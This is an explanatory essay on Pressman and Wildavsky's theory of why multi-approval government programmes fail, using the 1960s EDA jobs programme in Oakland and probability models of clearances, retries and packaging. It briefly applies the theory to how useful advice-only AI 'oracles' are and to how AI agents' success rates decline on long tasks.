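# The complexity of joint action in public policy, and what it implies for superhuman advice carried out by government

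## The Oakland programme and the question it raised

The complexity of joint action is an argument in political science about why governments often fail to deliver programmes they have already adopted and funded. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky put it forward in 1973 in *Implementation*, a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. They argued that a programme which needs many separate approvals will probably fail even when each one is likely, because the probabilities multiply. Oakland illustrated this well because the usual causes of failure were absent. Congress had supplied the money and the local parties liked the idea, but after several years the programme had achieved very little.

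The book sold well, went through three editions, and gave later scholars a common starting point. In *The EDA in Oakland*, a review essay on the book's influence, O'Toole (2011) compares its standing to that of Woodrow Wilson's 1887 essay, which scholars treat as the founding text of public administration. He thinks the honour is somewhat misleading in both cases. Pressman and Wildavsky said they had no earlier literature to rely on, which O'Toole calls dubious because they had passed over almost all the work in public administration. The book was also part of a University of California Press series on Oakland, as the essay *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy* points out, though few people now remember the series.

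Implementation, in this literature, means carrying out a policy after it has been adopted and funded. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975), in *The Policy Implementation Process*, say it begins once legislators have passed the law and committed the funds, or once a court has ruled and issued its decree. They quote Pressman and Wildavsky: "You can't finish what you haven't started." A bill that dies in committee is therefore not a failure of implementation. If the Oakland programme failed, it was a failure of implementation, because the funds were available from 1966.

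### What the EDA promised

The Economic Development Administration (EDA) is a bureau of the US Department of Commerce that dates from the Public Works and Economic Development Act of 1965. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Development Administration* (2026), its task is to help state and local bodies bring business, jobs and investment to economically distressed areas. In its early years it did this mostly by paying for construction. In *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, the economist William Miernyk (1977) found that about three-quarters of the $1.9 billion it had committed by mid-1973 went to public works such as sewers, docks and industrial sites, and 17 per cent to loans and guarantees for businesses. He thought public works appealed partly for political reasons, because hardly anyone objects to them on principle and everyone can see the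 finished result.

Oakland was an odd place to apply this method. The campaign for federal help to depressed areas had begun in the 1950s with towns like Lowell, Massachusetts, and Altoona, Pennsylvania, and its sponsors later added rural counties to win votes in Congress. Oakland was a port city inside a large metropolitan labour market where unemployment was 5 per cent in 1965. Its problem was unemployment among particular groups. The rate among women in the city rose from 7.8 per cent in 1960 to 10.8 per cent in 1966. The rate among men had fallen slightly, to 6.6 per cent, but young black men were doing very badly, and many of them had left school without the most basic skills. Another federal agency, the Office of Economic Opportunity, had already tried to get young people like these into ordinary jobs, with little success. Miernyk thought the EDA had picked a very difficult target.

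In April 1966 the EDA announced about $23 million of public works for the city and promised some 3,000 jobs. That comes to under $8,000 a job. The largest item was an aircraft maintenance hangar at the airport, with a federal grant of $10.6 million. Most of the rest was for a marine terminal and an industrial park.

The hangar was supposed to produce jobs indirectly. The EDA would give the money to the Port of Oakland, the local public agency that ran the harbour and the airport. The Port would build the hangar and lease it to World Airways, a private airline. In return for a building it had not had to finance, World Airways would hire unemployed residents, first for construction and then for permanent maintenance jobs. Few of the unemployed had the skills for the maintenance jobs, so somebody would also have to train them. And since the airline would get its building before it hired most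 of the workers, the government needed some way to make it keep its promise to hire them.

This is joint action, which goes ahead only if several independent organisations each do their part. The EDA could not hire mechanics. World Airways could, but had no particular reason to look for them among the long-term unemployed, and the Port could put up a building without affecting who worked in it.

At the start everyone was in favour, since each party stood to gain something. The Port would get new facilities with federal help, and World Airways would get a new home. The *Oakland Tribune* published a drawing of the "superhangar" that April. A typed note on the back of the print, now in the collection of the Oakland Museum of California, gives the airline's purpose but has nothing about hiring the unemployed. World Airways meant to bring together its maintenance, flight operations and headquarters,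 then scattered over several buildings at the old airport, in a structure big enough for the Lockheed C-5A, the largest jet of the day.

The EDA set up a special task force for Oakland, made up mainly of young staff members who were in a hurry. According to Miernyk, the agency's Washington staff apparently did not share their urgency, and he found no evidence that the task force sped anything up. Projects also had to pass the agency's usual tests of administrative and financial soundness. The agency therefore wanted quick results, jobs for poor black residents and careful handling of public money, and an official could serve any one of these aims by obstructing another.

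### The hangar and the training plan

The trouble began with the contract between the EDA and World Airways. The agency wanted to be able to reclaim money if it was later dissatisfied with the airline's hiring. World Airways objected to every version of such a clause and eventually agreed only to put a hiring plan into the initial contract. The EDA therefore had a statement of intentions but little means of enforcing it.

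In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned, an overrun of almost half the original grant, and asked the EDA to pay the difference. The Port and the airline now needed something from the EDA, so its officials used the request to press again for stronger commitments on hiring and affirmative action. This continued into early 1969, when the agency turned the Port down. Construction did not go forward in the meantime. World Airways seems to have threatened at least once to pull out if the EDA exposed it to more financial risk, and early in 1969 it replaced its hiring plan with one that promised less minority employment.

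None of the parties had turned against the hangar. The EDA was trying to protect both the programme's purpose and the taxpayer's money, the Port could not afford the building, and the airline was behaving as a private company normally does when asked to carry an open-ended risk. Each of these positions is easy to defend, but the conflict between them took up three years.

The training plan failed separately and more completely. It needed approval from World Airways, the EDA, California's employment department, and units within the Department of Labor and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). After nearly two years of reviews and negotiations, HEW vetoed the plan in 1968, and World Airways withdrew from all planning for worker training.

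This episode illustrates three terms needed for Pressman and Wildavsky's argument. A decision point is a moment when one or more participants must agree before the programme can go on. A clearance is one participant's approval at one decision point. Approval of the training plan was one decision point, and it required at least five clearances, or more if the units inside the two federal departments count separately. A veto point is a place in a process where a refusal stops or delays the whole process. HEW's review turned out to be one, since the other four bodies' consent could not make up for the lack of HEW's. Pressman and Wildavsky counted seventy clearances for the Oakland programme as a whole.

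In the autumn of 1970, four and a half years after the announcement, Oakland had neither a hangar nor a training programme. The contracts for the hangar's architectural plans came only in mid-1971. By the end of that year the EDA had paid out about $10 million of the $23 million, and the programme had created at most 100 new jobs, about 3 per cent of the number promised. Only a small fraction of those jobs went to the long-term unemployed. These totals are rough because the record does not give a clean year-by-year series, but no plausible correction would bring the number of jobs near the promised 3,000. Slow starts were common at the agency. The GAO, in *Changes Proposed for the Funding of Public Works Projects* (1977), found that more than half of the EDA's public works projects took over a year to get under construction.

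The hangar was eventually built. Oakland San Francisco Bay Airport's *OAK Backgrounder* (2026), a history of the airport for the press, records both the $10.6 million grant and the later dedication of a maintenance centre where World Airways would service the aircraft of 14 airlines. It had room for four Boeing 747s at once. Anyone who judges the project only as airport construction will call it late and expensive, and will probably find no other fault. But the plans for who would work there were not fulfilled. This matters for the rest of the report because "the programme failed" can mean that nothing was built, that it was built too late, or that it was built without achieving the purpose that had justified it.

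Pressman and Wildavsky counted the West Oakland Health Center, a small EDA project in one of the city's poor neighbourhoods, as a success. The clinic and the hangar shared an agency, a city and a period, but they differed in too many other ways to serve as a controlled comparison. The clinic was much smaller, and success was easier to achieve. Miernyk sorted the EDA's public works by their connection to business growth, and used the word "amenity" for projects that met a community need without any link to a particular firm or industry. A health centre fits that description, because it can succeed by giving patients access to a doctor, without anyone having to get an airline to change its hiring. The hangar was at the other end of his scale, among the works directly linked to a named employer, which received only 7 per cent of the EDA's public works money nationally. That link made it, on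 paper, one of the agency's better prospects for creating jobs.

### A disputed verdict

The mayor of Oakland, John Reading, did not accept that the programme had failed. After the *New York Times* ran a favourable review of the book, he wrote to the reviewer that he had read it "with both sorrow and indignation". He said the Port had told him that the Seventh Street marine terminal and the industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 per cent of them for minority workers. Miernyk, who reports the exchange, also gives a larger figure for the money, over $26 million on fifty-three projects by the end of 1972.

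The two accounts imply very different costs per job. Ten million dollars for fewer than 100 jobs is more than $100,000 a job, while twenty-six million for 5,000 jobs is about $5,200, which would be less than the EDA originally promised. Some of the gap comes from counting different things. Miernyk's total covers every EDA project in the city and extends a year later, while the lower figures concern the 1966 package. The mayor left out the hangar and relied on the two projects that had gone best.

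Miernyk looked for independent evidence but found none that would settle the matter. The government published regular employment figures for the San Francisco-Oakland labour market area, which covered Alameda, Contra Costa, Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo counties. A few thousand jobs at one terminal would not be noticeable in figures for an area that large. He noted that unemployment in the area rose from 5.0 per cent in 1965 to 5.7 per cent in 1972. That does not count against the mayor, because the rate might have risen further without the terminal.

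The figures for the city alone are not much more help. Between 1966 and 1970 unemployment rose from 6.6 to 7.8 per cent among Oakland's men and fell from 10.8 to 8 per cent among its women. The share of employed residents who worked inside the city fell from 69 per cent in 1960 to 50.6 per cent in 1970. Many people were evidently commuting across city lines, so a new job on the Oakland waterfront might easily go to someone from another town, and a resident might find work that had nothing to do with the EDA.

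Settling the dispute would have required a list of the people hired at the terminal and the industrial park, with their addresses and previous employment, and an estimate of what the Port would have built without federal help. Miernyk had neither. The mayor's number also came from the Port, which had received the grants, but a working marine terminal could account for several thousand jobs in and around it. Probably the EDA helped to pay for some useful port facilities, these brought an uncertain number of jobs, and the programme did very little for the unemployed residents it was launched to help. The mayor's letter does little to rebut that last charge, because even if 2,000 of the jobs went to minority workers, the figure does not show how many of them had been out of work.

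### Three explanations

Pressman and Wildavsky gave three reasons for the outcome. One was the number of participants and their differing views of the programme. The EDA task force saw the hangar as an urgent answer to black unemployment, whereas World Airways saw it simply as a building. People who agree that something should happen can still disagree about how soon, on what terms and at whose expense. The initial enthusiasm hid these disagreements because nobody had yet had to pay for anything.

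The number of decision points was another cause of the failure. In April 1966 the parties agreed to a general idea, and they then had to agree again on the contract, the overrun, the hiring plan and the training. The causes of failure, in the book's words, "were of a prosaic and everyday character". Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, restates this as the general proposition that the more links there are between a policy's intention and its final result, the less likely the two are to match. He adds that policy makers still commonly believe this, although researchers had hardly tested it since the early 1980s.

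Pressman and Wildavsky's remaining explanation was that the programme rested on a doubtful economic theory. The EDA subsidised capital, such as a hangar or a terminal, in the hope that employers would later hire unemployed residents. It could instead have subsidised wages, paying employers for each unemployed resident they had already hired. Employers in Oakland were not hiring a particular group of residents, but the city had no general shortage of business investment, as a declining mill town does.

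If that is right, the approvals were only part of the trouble, and perhaps not the main part. Even if every clearance had come through in a month and World Airways had got its hangar by 1968, most of the unemployed would not have qualified for the skilled maintenance jobs there. A training programme might have closed the gap, but Miernyk's account of the earlier federal effort with the same young people gives little reason to expect it. The two kinds of explanation are also connected, because a good part of the complexity came from the roundabout plan. A wage subsidy paid after hiring would have needed no clause for taking money back and led to no fight over a cost overrun, so a plan based on a sounder theory would have needed fewer approvals.

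Oakland is a single case, and the authors chose it after newspapers had made it notorious. O'Toole remarks that the book tells a gripping story and then fits a theory to it. A story of that sort can show how a programme fails even when its supporters all want it to succeed, but not how often this happens, or whether other programmes get through just as many approvals and go unstudied.

### Advice that others must carry out

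The same problem has since come up with advice-only AI systems, or oracles, which answer questions and propose plans but take no action themselves. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares oracles with systems that carry out commands and systems that pursue long-range aims on their own. It gives one reason to prefer an oracle, which is that someone who wants to isolate a powerful system from the world might do better to ask it for blueprints than for actions. It also records Bostrom's warning that people could misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. A government might, for instance, ask one how to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all rivals.

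The value of an AI's advice depends on what officials can do with it. An AI might produce a ten-year plan with several hundred steps, far better than any human planner could devise, but ministries, contractors, courts and legislators would have to carry it out. If long plans usually fail at that stage, the government gains perhaps a modest lead, and restricting the AI to advice limits what anyone can do with it. If governments can carry out long plans when the instructions are good enough, advice is worth nearly as much as action and the restriction protects much less. Oakland gives some support to both views. A better adviser would surely have told the EDA in 1966 that it was subsidising the wrong thing, but it is harder to say what advice would have got the training plan past HEW.

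## How the chance of success multiplies across approvals

Pressman and Wildavsky argued that the program needed so many agreements that somebody was almost bound to refuse something, as HEW did when it vetoed the training plan. In "The Complexity of Joint Action", the fifth chapter of *Implementation*, they went through the history of the EDA's public works in Oakland, listed the decisions that had to go the right way, and counted the participants who had to agree to each. They found 30 decision points and 70 clearances, an average of between two and three clearances per decision. The training plan needed at least five, more than most decisions did.

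A count like this requires some judgement about who is a separate participant. A count made afterwards also includes decisions that arose only because something had gone wrong, such as the one on the hangar's cost overrun, which nobody could have listed in April 1966. A programme that runs into trouble will therefore look more complex in retrospect than one that runs smoothly, and some of that extra complexity will be a result of the trouble.

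### From two approvals to seventy

Suppose the EDA accepts plans of a certain kind nine times out of ten, and so does World Airways. If the airline's answer has no connection with the agency's, both accept in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases. A third participant with the same odds brings this down to 0.73, and a fourth to 0.66. In general, when n participants must all agree, and each agrees independently with probability p, the chance that they all do is

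P = p^n

This multiplicative model is a special case of a rule that holds for any series of approvals. The chance that everyone agrees equals the chance that the first participant agrees, multiplied by the chance that each later participant agrees given that everyone before them has. Independence means that earlier answers make no difference, so these conditions drop out. If the probabilities are also equal, their product is a power of p.

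The table applies the formula to 70 clearances. Its last column shows how many clearances it takes for the overall chance of success to fall below one half.

| Chance of each clearance (p) | Chance of getting all 70 | Clearances that bring the chance below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.93 | 693 |

Even if each approval is 80 per cent likely, a programme that needs 70 of them will get them all only about once in six million attempts. At 90 per cent it will succeed about once in 1,600 attempts, and at 95 per cent about once in 36. The programme has a roughly even chance only when each approval is 99 per cent likely. Much shorter chains can also fail often. At 90 per cent each, the five clearances for the training plan would all have come through only 59 per cent of the time.

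A planner can also use the formula in reverse to find how reliable each approval must be. Since p = P^(1/n), an even chance of success over 70 clearances requires p of about 0.990, which allows about one refusal in every 100 requests. A 90 per cent chance requires p of about 0.9985, which allows about one in 665. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent therefore means eliminating about 85 per cent of refusals, even though p rises by less than 0.01.

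Reducing the number of approvals is usually easier than making each one more likely. If each approval has a 95 per cent chance, cutting the number from 70 to 14 raises the chance of success from 3 per cent to 49 per cent. Pressman and Wildavsky drew this lesson themselves. *The Theory–Practice Issue in Policy Implementation Research* (O'Toole, 2004) summarises their advice as telling government to lower its sights and keep things simple.

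O'Toole points out that such advice has a political side, because if complicated programmes nearly always fail, that is an argument for attempting fewer of them. Eugene Bardach, another early scholar of implementation, concluded in 1977 that government ought not to do many of the things liberal reformers had asked of it, although the case he had studied was largely a success. In the 1980s O'Toole interviewed some of President Reagan's political appointees and found them enthusiastic about implementation research, because they expected more studies to uncover more failures and so build support for smaller government.

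### How much depends on p

Raising p by 1 per cent roughly doubles the chance of getting all 70 clearances, because 1.01 to the power 70 is about 2. At p = 0.97 the programme has a 12 per cent chance of success, at 0.98 it has 24 per cent, and at 0.99 it has 49 per cent. Few people who deal with a federal department could say whether it approves 97 or 99 per cent of reasonable requests, but the programme is about four times as likely to succeed at the higher rate.

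Errors in the number of clearances matter much less than errors in p. At p = 0.99, the chance of success would be 55 per cent if Pressman and Wildavsky had overcounted by ten, and 45 per cent if they had undercounted by ten. Either mistake changes the result by about five percentage points, while lowering p to 0.98 reduces it by 25.

Measuring p accurately enough would be hard. Over Oakland's 70 clearances, the expected number of refusals is 0.7 if p is 0.99 and 1.4 if it is 0.98, and a single programme provides too little data to distinguish the two. If a researcher collected 1,000 comparable clearances from many programmes and found ten refusals, her best estimate of p would be 0.99, with a margin of error from about 0.984 to 0.996. Over 70 clearances, that range corresponds to a chance of success from one third to three quarters. She would also have to decide what counts as a refusal,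 because she could reasonably record World Airways' response to the EDA's hiring terms as a yes, a no or several of each.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that the approvals are independent, equally likely and all essential, that each participant decides once, and that the programme either succeeds completely or fails.

Pressman and Wildavsky defended the assumption that approvals are independent by pointing out that power in the United States is fragmented. Federal departments, states, cities and private companies have their own legal powers, money and people to please, and usually none of them can command the others. HEW did not have to accept the training plan just because California's employment department liked it. The EDA's only hold over World Airways was their contract, which was itself in dispute.

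This is a good reason to think that one approval does not guarantee the next. Independence is a stronger claim, because it means that one approval does not change the chance of the next at all. Two agencies with no authority over each other may still respond to the same election or newspaper story, and so tend to agree or refuse together. In Oakland, the terms that won one party's approval sometimes made another's less likely. A clause strong enough to satisfy the EDA, for example, was likely to put off World Airways.

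These connections can change the chance of success a great deal. Suppose a programme needs 70 clearances, each with a 99 per cent chance of being granted. If the refusals always occur together, the programme succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If no two ever occur together, the 1 per cent risks add up to 70 per cent, and it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If the clearances are independent, it succeeds 49 per cent of the time. Independence is therefore not the most pessimistic assumption, though critics have mostly objected that it is too pessimistic.

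The model assumes that participants decide once and that every clearance is essential, so any refusal is final. Pressman and Wildavsky described a programme as needing a clearance at every potentially fatal juncture. The training plan fits this description fairly well. The hangar does not, because the EDA and the airline went through several drafts before they signed, and a model that allowed each participant one attempt would have recorded a failure at the first objection. HEW's refusal also ended the training without stopping the building, so a refusal at one of the 70 clearances evidently did not always stop the whole programme.

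The definition of success matters as much as the number of clearances. Suppose the 70 clearances belong to five separate projects with 14 each, and p is 0.95. Each project then has a 49 per cent chance of success. All five succeed less than 3 per cent of the time, as in the table, but at least one succeeds 96 per cent of the time, and on average between two and three do. A critic who wants everything that was promised will call this programme almost hopeless, while a mayor who is content with one project, such as a marine terminal, will think its prospects good. Mayor Reading's disagreement with the book was partly about how to define success.

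Assuming equal probabilities simplifies the calculation and does not understate the chance of success, since unequal probabilities with the same average would lower it slightly. But the assumption hides which participants are most likely to block agreement. If 69 participants each agree 99.9 per cent of the time and one agrees half the time, the overall chance is 47 per cent, close to the figure for 70 participants at 99 per cent each. An official who wins over the one difficult participant raises the chance to 93 per cent, whereas winning over any one of 70 equally likely participants barely changes it.

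### Whether the calculation proves anything

In *Improbable Implementation* (1989), the urban planning scholar Ernest Alexander called the model's result a paradox, because some federal programmes plainly succeed, which is hard to explain if approval is as unlikely as the formula implies. Another critic had already relaxed the assumption that approvals are independent and reached a much more hopeful result. Alexander tested how sensitive the model was, looked for evidence behind its range of probabilities, and asked how well it matched implementation in general.

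He concluded that the "proof" depended on its assumptions and computations, that the probability estimates had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of implementation. The table supports his first point, since moving p from 0.95 to 0.999 changes the forecast from near-certain failure to near-certain success. His second point is more damaging. Pressman and Wildavsky counted the clearances, n, from the record, but they had no similar record of how often agencies agree. They therefore assumed a value for p, which affects the result far more than n does.

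The assumptions suggest that in the special case, every participant can really refuse, each decides once without regard to what the others have done, and the programme is worthless unless all of them agree. Some processes come close, such as a permit that needs signatures from several offices that never speak to each other. The EDA, the Port and World Airways fit the case less well because they dealt with each other for years.

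Alexander also suggested that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on one another. If so, the fragmentation that Pressman and Wildavsky used to justify their arithmetic would be one cause of programmes failing, and a country or policy field with closer ties between organisations would need a different model. The Oakland case fits this suggestion poorly. Dependence gives organisations something to bargain with as well as a reason to deal with each other, and when the cost overrun made the Port and the airline dependent on the EDA, the result was deadlock.

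The calculation therefore works better as a warning than as a forecast. When a programme needs many agreements, the chance of getting them all can be very low even if each one is likely, and planners tend to overlook this. But the formula cannot show that Oakland's programme was doomed in 1966, because nobody knew the probability of each agreement. O'Toole puts "demonstrate" in quotation marks when he describes what the calculation seemed to do.

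### The same equation in other fields

The economist Michael Kremer used the same multiplication in his 1993 O-ring theory of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his theory, one badly done task can ruin the whole product, so a skilled worker is worth most alongside other skilled workers. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to AI agents' performance on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, assembled by the research organisation METR. If a long task is a string of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole, then doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. This model fitted the data roughly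 as well as METR's own curve. Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task, and found that the rate fell as a task went on for every AI model, and fell even faster for humans. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. On the revised estimate, doubling the length of a task that an agent completes half the time cuts its chance of success to about 35 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent predicted by the half-life model. The revised curve is still uncertain at the extremes. Hamilton found that it fits the data about as well as METR's curve, but Ord estimates that the two differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task an agent can complete 99 per cent of the time.

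Part of that decline may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Ord noted in 2025 that even if each task has a constant failure rate, the rate across the whole set will appear to fall, because the hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones. Government programmes also differ in difficulty, which partly resolves Alexander's paradox. Suppose that half of all programmes deal with participants who agree 90 per cent of the time, and the other half with participants who agree 99.9 per cent of the time. The average approval rate is just under 95 per cent, and putting that average into the formula suggests that about one programme in 38 would get through 70 clearances. In fact, almost none of the difficult programmes and 93 per cent of the easy ones would get through, so nearly half would succeed overall. A programme that had already obtained its first 20 clearances would very probably be an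 easy one, and its officials would have good reason to be optimistic about the remaining 50.

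## Retries, packages and backup routes

Differences between programmes explain some of the successes that the multiplicative model fails to predict. Others happen because officials seldom give up at the first refusal. They ask again (persistence), settle several matters in one negotiation (packaging), line up allies before they approach doubters (bandwagons), and abandon part of a programme to save the rest (policy reduction). Elinor Bowen, the critic who relaxed the model's assumption of independence, used these terms for the tactics in 1982.

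Pressman and Wildavsky had used only the multiplication rule from probability theory. Bowen also used the addition rule, by which the chance that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both happen. She used conditional probability as well, which is the chance of one event given that another has happened. With these she reached a much more hopeful view of implementation and drew advice from it for officials. *The Journal of Public Policy in perspective* (2011) reprinted her article as one of five from the journal's past issues.

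The tactics are Bowen's, but the numbers in the worked examples below don't come from her article, and nobody has measured the probabilities. Most of the examples start with 70 clearances at p = 0.95, which gives a 3 per cent chance of success under the original formula.

### Asking again

Suppose an agency approves a request with probability p, and after a refusal it approves a second request with probability q. The chance of getting the clearance in one or two attempts is

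p + (1 − p)q

If a first refusal doesn't affect the second answer, q equals p. At p = 0.95, the chance of getting a given clearance is then 99.75 per cent, and the chance of getting all 70 is 84 per cent. With k independent attempts, the chance of getting a given clearance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows the resulting chance of getting all 70.

| Chance of approval at each attempt | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
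|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

At p = 0.95, only three or four of the 70 participants would refuse the first time, and asking each of them once more is enough to turn a programme that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

An agency that fails to get its money in one annual budget can ask again in the next. Agencies also use this yearly chance to put off work they do not want. Montjoy and O'Toole (1979), in *Toward a Theory of Policy Implementation*, suggest that an agency with an unwelcome new duty and no new money may do best to make a token effort, record its difficulties and use them to argue for more funds in the next budget.

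All of this depends on q. An official who refused because a form was incomplete or the year's money had run out may well approve the next request, but one who refused because the law forbids the project will refuse again. If second requests succeed 80 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all 70 clearances is 49 per cent. If they succeed half the time, it is 17 per cent. When half of all refusals are final, no number of retries can raise the chance above 17 per cent.

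An applicant who learns from the refusal can do better than the formula suggests by changing the second request. The EDA and World Airways reached their contract this way, but the EDA had to give up most of its power to reclaim the money. A high q may therefore only mean that the applicant is now asking for less.

Applicants also have to notice a refusal before they can retry. Montjoy and O'Toole expect agencies that dislike an order to resist it through endless delays or reports written to look like progress, because open defiance is more dangerous. An applicant may then wait months before discovering the refusal. Even without such concealment, retries take time, which the arithmetic leaves out.

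### Settling several approvals together

If officials group the clearances into m packages, and negotiate each package as a whole with probability r of success, the programme succeeds with probability

r^m

Seven packages of ten clearances each, at r = 0.95 per package, give a 70 per cent chance of success. Most of the gain comes from the assumed value of r rather than from the change in procedure. Ten separate clearances at 0.95 each have a 60 per cent chance of all coming through. If a package did no better than this, all seven would succeed 3 per cent of the time, as before. The example therefore assumes that negotiating ten matters together raises the chance of agreement from 60 to 95 per cent. If the chance rose only to 80 per cent, the programme would succeed about one time in five.

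Joint negotiation can raise the chance of agreement because it lets participants trade. A port authority that will not accept a hiring clause for nothing may accept one in return for a larger grant. In Oakland the parties took up their disagreements one after another, often when one party wanted something and had little to offer in exchange. If the EDA had insisted on settling the building money, hiring terms and training in a single agreement before it announced anything, World Airways might have accepted stronger terms. It might also have refused, but then the EDA would have learned this in 1966 and could have spent the money on something else.

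Some countries package approvals routinely. In corporatist systems, governments negotiate policy directly with the main organised interests, such as unions and employers' federations, which commit to it before it takes effect. O'Toole (2004) cites cross-national evidence that corporatist countries carry out policies more easily once the main parties agree, but have more trouble adopting new ones quickly when circumstances change. Packaging evidently moves some of the difficulty from implementation to adoption. A researcher who counts failures only after a law has passed would see the benefit of packaging but miss much of that added difficulty.

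Packaging fails when one item is unacceptable to somebody who cares little about the others. Suppose a package has nine items that each have a 99 per cent chance of approval and a tenth with a 50 per cent chance. If bargaining changes nobody's mind, the package succeeds 46 per cent of the time, while the other nine items alone would succeed 91 per cent of the time. HEW's veto of the training plan did not stop the hangar because the two were separate. Tying them together would have helped only if HEW had wanted the hangar enough to compromise on the training, and it had no obvious reason to, since its responsibilities were health, education and welfare.

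### Bandwagons

The original formula multiplies the chances of the approvals, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, so their order makes no difference. Order matters when each approval raises the chance of the next, because each chance then depends on the approvals that came before.

Suppose the first participant refuses 5 per cent of the time, and every approval cuts the next participant's chance of refusing by a tenth. Most of the danger then comes early, because the risk of refusal at the next clearance falls to 1.7 per cent after ten approvals and 0.6 per cent after twenty. The whole programme succeeds 60 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if the risk stays at 5 per cent. With a weaker bandwagon effect, where each approval cuts the risk by only a hundredth, the chance of success is about 8 per cent.

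One approval might lead to another for ordinary reasons. A reviewer with little time may take a colleague's approval as evidence that a plan is sound. A federal grant that requires matching money gives a state a reason to commit its own. Approval from outside can also strengthen the people inside an agency who already favoured a change. Montjoy and O'Toole describe officials who use an external requirement this way, telling reluctant colleagues, "They are forcing us to do this."

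An official trying to start a bandwagon has to choose whom to ask first. Suppose an ally agrees 90 per cent of the time, whether asked first or second. A doubter agrees half the time if asked first, and 80 per cent of the time once the ally has committed. Starting with the ally gives a 72 per cent chance that both agree, and starting with the doubter gives 45 per cent. A human or AI adviser could work out a good order, because this requires information about the participants but no authority over them.

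Approvals that commit the participants to nothing, like the early ones in Oakland, create only a weak bandwagon effect. A mayor's public support is much weaker evidence to a cautious federal reviewer than a signed contract or money already in the bank. Once the other participants have made large commitments, the last to decide may have an unusually strong bargaining position, since a refusal would waste what the others have put in. That participant may be more inclined to ask for something in return than to join quietly.

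Approvals that merely follow other approvals also add little new judgement. If 69 reviewers each assume that someone else has checked whether a subsidised hangar will help unemployed residents, the programme will get through its clearances and still not help those residents.

### Saving part of the programme

Policy reduction means settling for less than the original programme. Officials can cut the number of clearances by dropping parts that need many of them, or split the programme so that each part can go ahead alone. If 70 clearances, each with probability p, are divided equally among m separate parts, each part succeeds with probability p^(70/m), and the expected number of successful parts is m × p^(70/m).

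Splitting a package doesn't change the chance of each approval, but one refusal no longer stops everything. This is why at least one project nearly always survived in the earlier example of five projects with 14 clearances each, although all five seldom did.

Splitting helps much less if the parts share approvals. Suppose 14 of the 70 clearances, such as those for the budget and the basic legal authority, apply to every part, and officials divide only the other 56. No part can go ahead without all 14, and at p = 0.95 the chance of getting them all is 49 per cent. The chance that at least one part goes ahead therefore cannot exceed 49 per cent, however many parts the programme has.

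The parts also have to be worth having on their own. The West Oakland Health Center was useful by itself, but a hangar without a training programme offered little to the unemployed people whose needs had justified the grant. More generally, the parts that are easiest to get approved are likely to be those that require the least from anyone, and they may not be the important ones.

### Approvals with a common cause

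Approvals can go together even if no participant pays attention to any other. A president's interest in a programme may make every federal department more helpful, and a recession may make every city and company more cautious. The following example shows how much this can matter. A programme has strong political backing with probability 0.8, in which case each participant approves 99.9 per cent of the time. Without backing, each approves 90 per cent of the time. The chance of getting all 70 clearances is

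0.8 × 0.999^70 + 0.2 × 0.9^70 ≈ 0.75

The average approval rate in this example is 97.9 per cent. If the 70 approvals were independent and each had that rate, all of them would be granted only 23 per cent of the time. Putting the correct average rate into the original formula would understate the chance of success by a factor of more than three.

The arithmetic is the same as for a mixture of easy and difficult programmes, but here it describes a single programme whose prospects officials may still be able to influence. Raising the chance of backing from 80 to 90 per cent raises the chance of success from 75 to 84 per cent, while making every participant in a backed programme completely reliable raises it only to 80 per cent. An official with limited time would therefore do better to look for a powerful sponsor than to work on the participants one at a time.

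A refusal is also more informative when the approvals share a cause. In this example, a refusal from the first participant makes it 96 per cent likely that the programme lacks backing, since refusals are a hundred times as common without it. Even if that participant relents the next day, the chance that the other 69 will all approve when first asked is about 4 per cent. Retries are still worth making. If every participant will consider a second request, and the answers are linked only by whether the programme has backing, the overall chance of getting every approval rises to 90 per cent, because nearly all programmes with backing and half of those without it get through.

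The links can also work against a programme when one refusal encourages others. Later reviewers may take a refusal as a sign that something is wrong with the plan, and people with private doubts may feel safer expressing them. In Oakland, World Airways withdrew from all planning for worker training after HEW's veto. Suppose each participant approves 95 per cent of the time and will consider a second request after a refusal. The chance of getting all 70 clearances is then 84 per cent. If the first refusal by anyone lowers everyone's approval rate to 80 per cent from then on, the chance falls to 15 per cent.

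Clustered refusals raise the chance of success in one example and lower it in the other. In the example of political backing, the average approval rate stays at 97.9 per cent, so concentrating the refusals in a few programmes leaves more programmes with none. In the other example, a refusal causes more refusals, which lowers the average rate as well. This does the most damage to a programme that could have survived an isolated refusal by asking again.

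To find out which kind of link is more common, a researcher would have to follow programmes from one approval to the next and record what happened after each refusal. Implementation scholars have seldom done this on a large scale. O'Toole (2000), in *Research on Policy Implementation*, reported that studies of large numbers of cases remained almost entirely cross-sectional, comparing many programmes at one time instead of following them over the years. Bowen's tactics are plausible, but Alexander's complaint about Pressman and Wildavsky applies to her side too, because its hopeful results depend on probabilities that nobody has estimated.

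### How the agencies' work fits together

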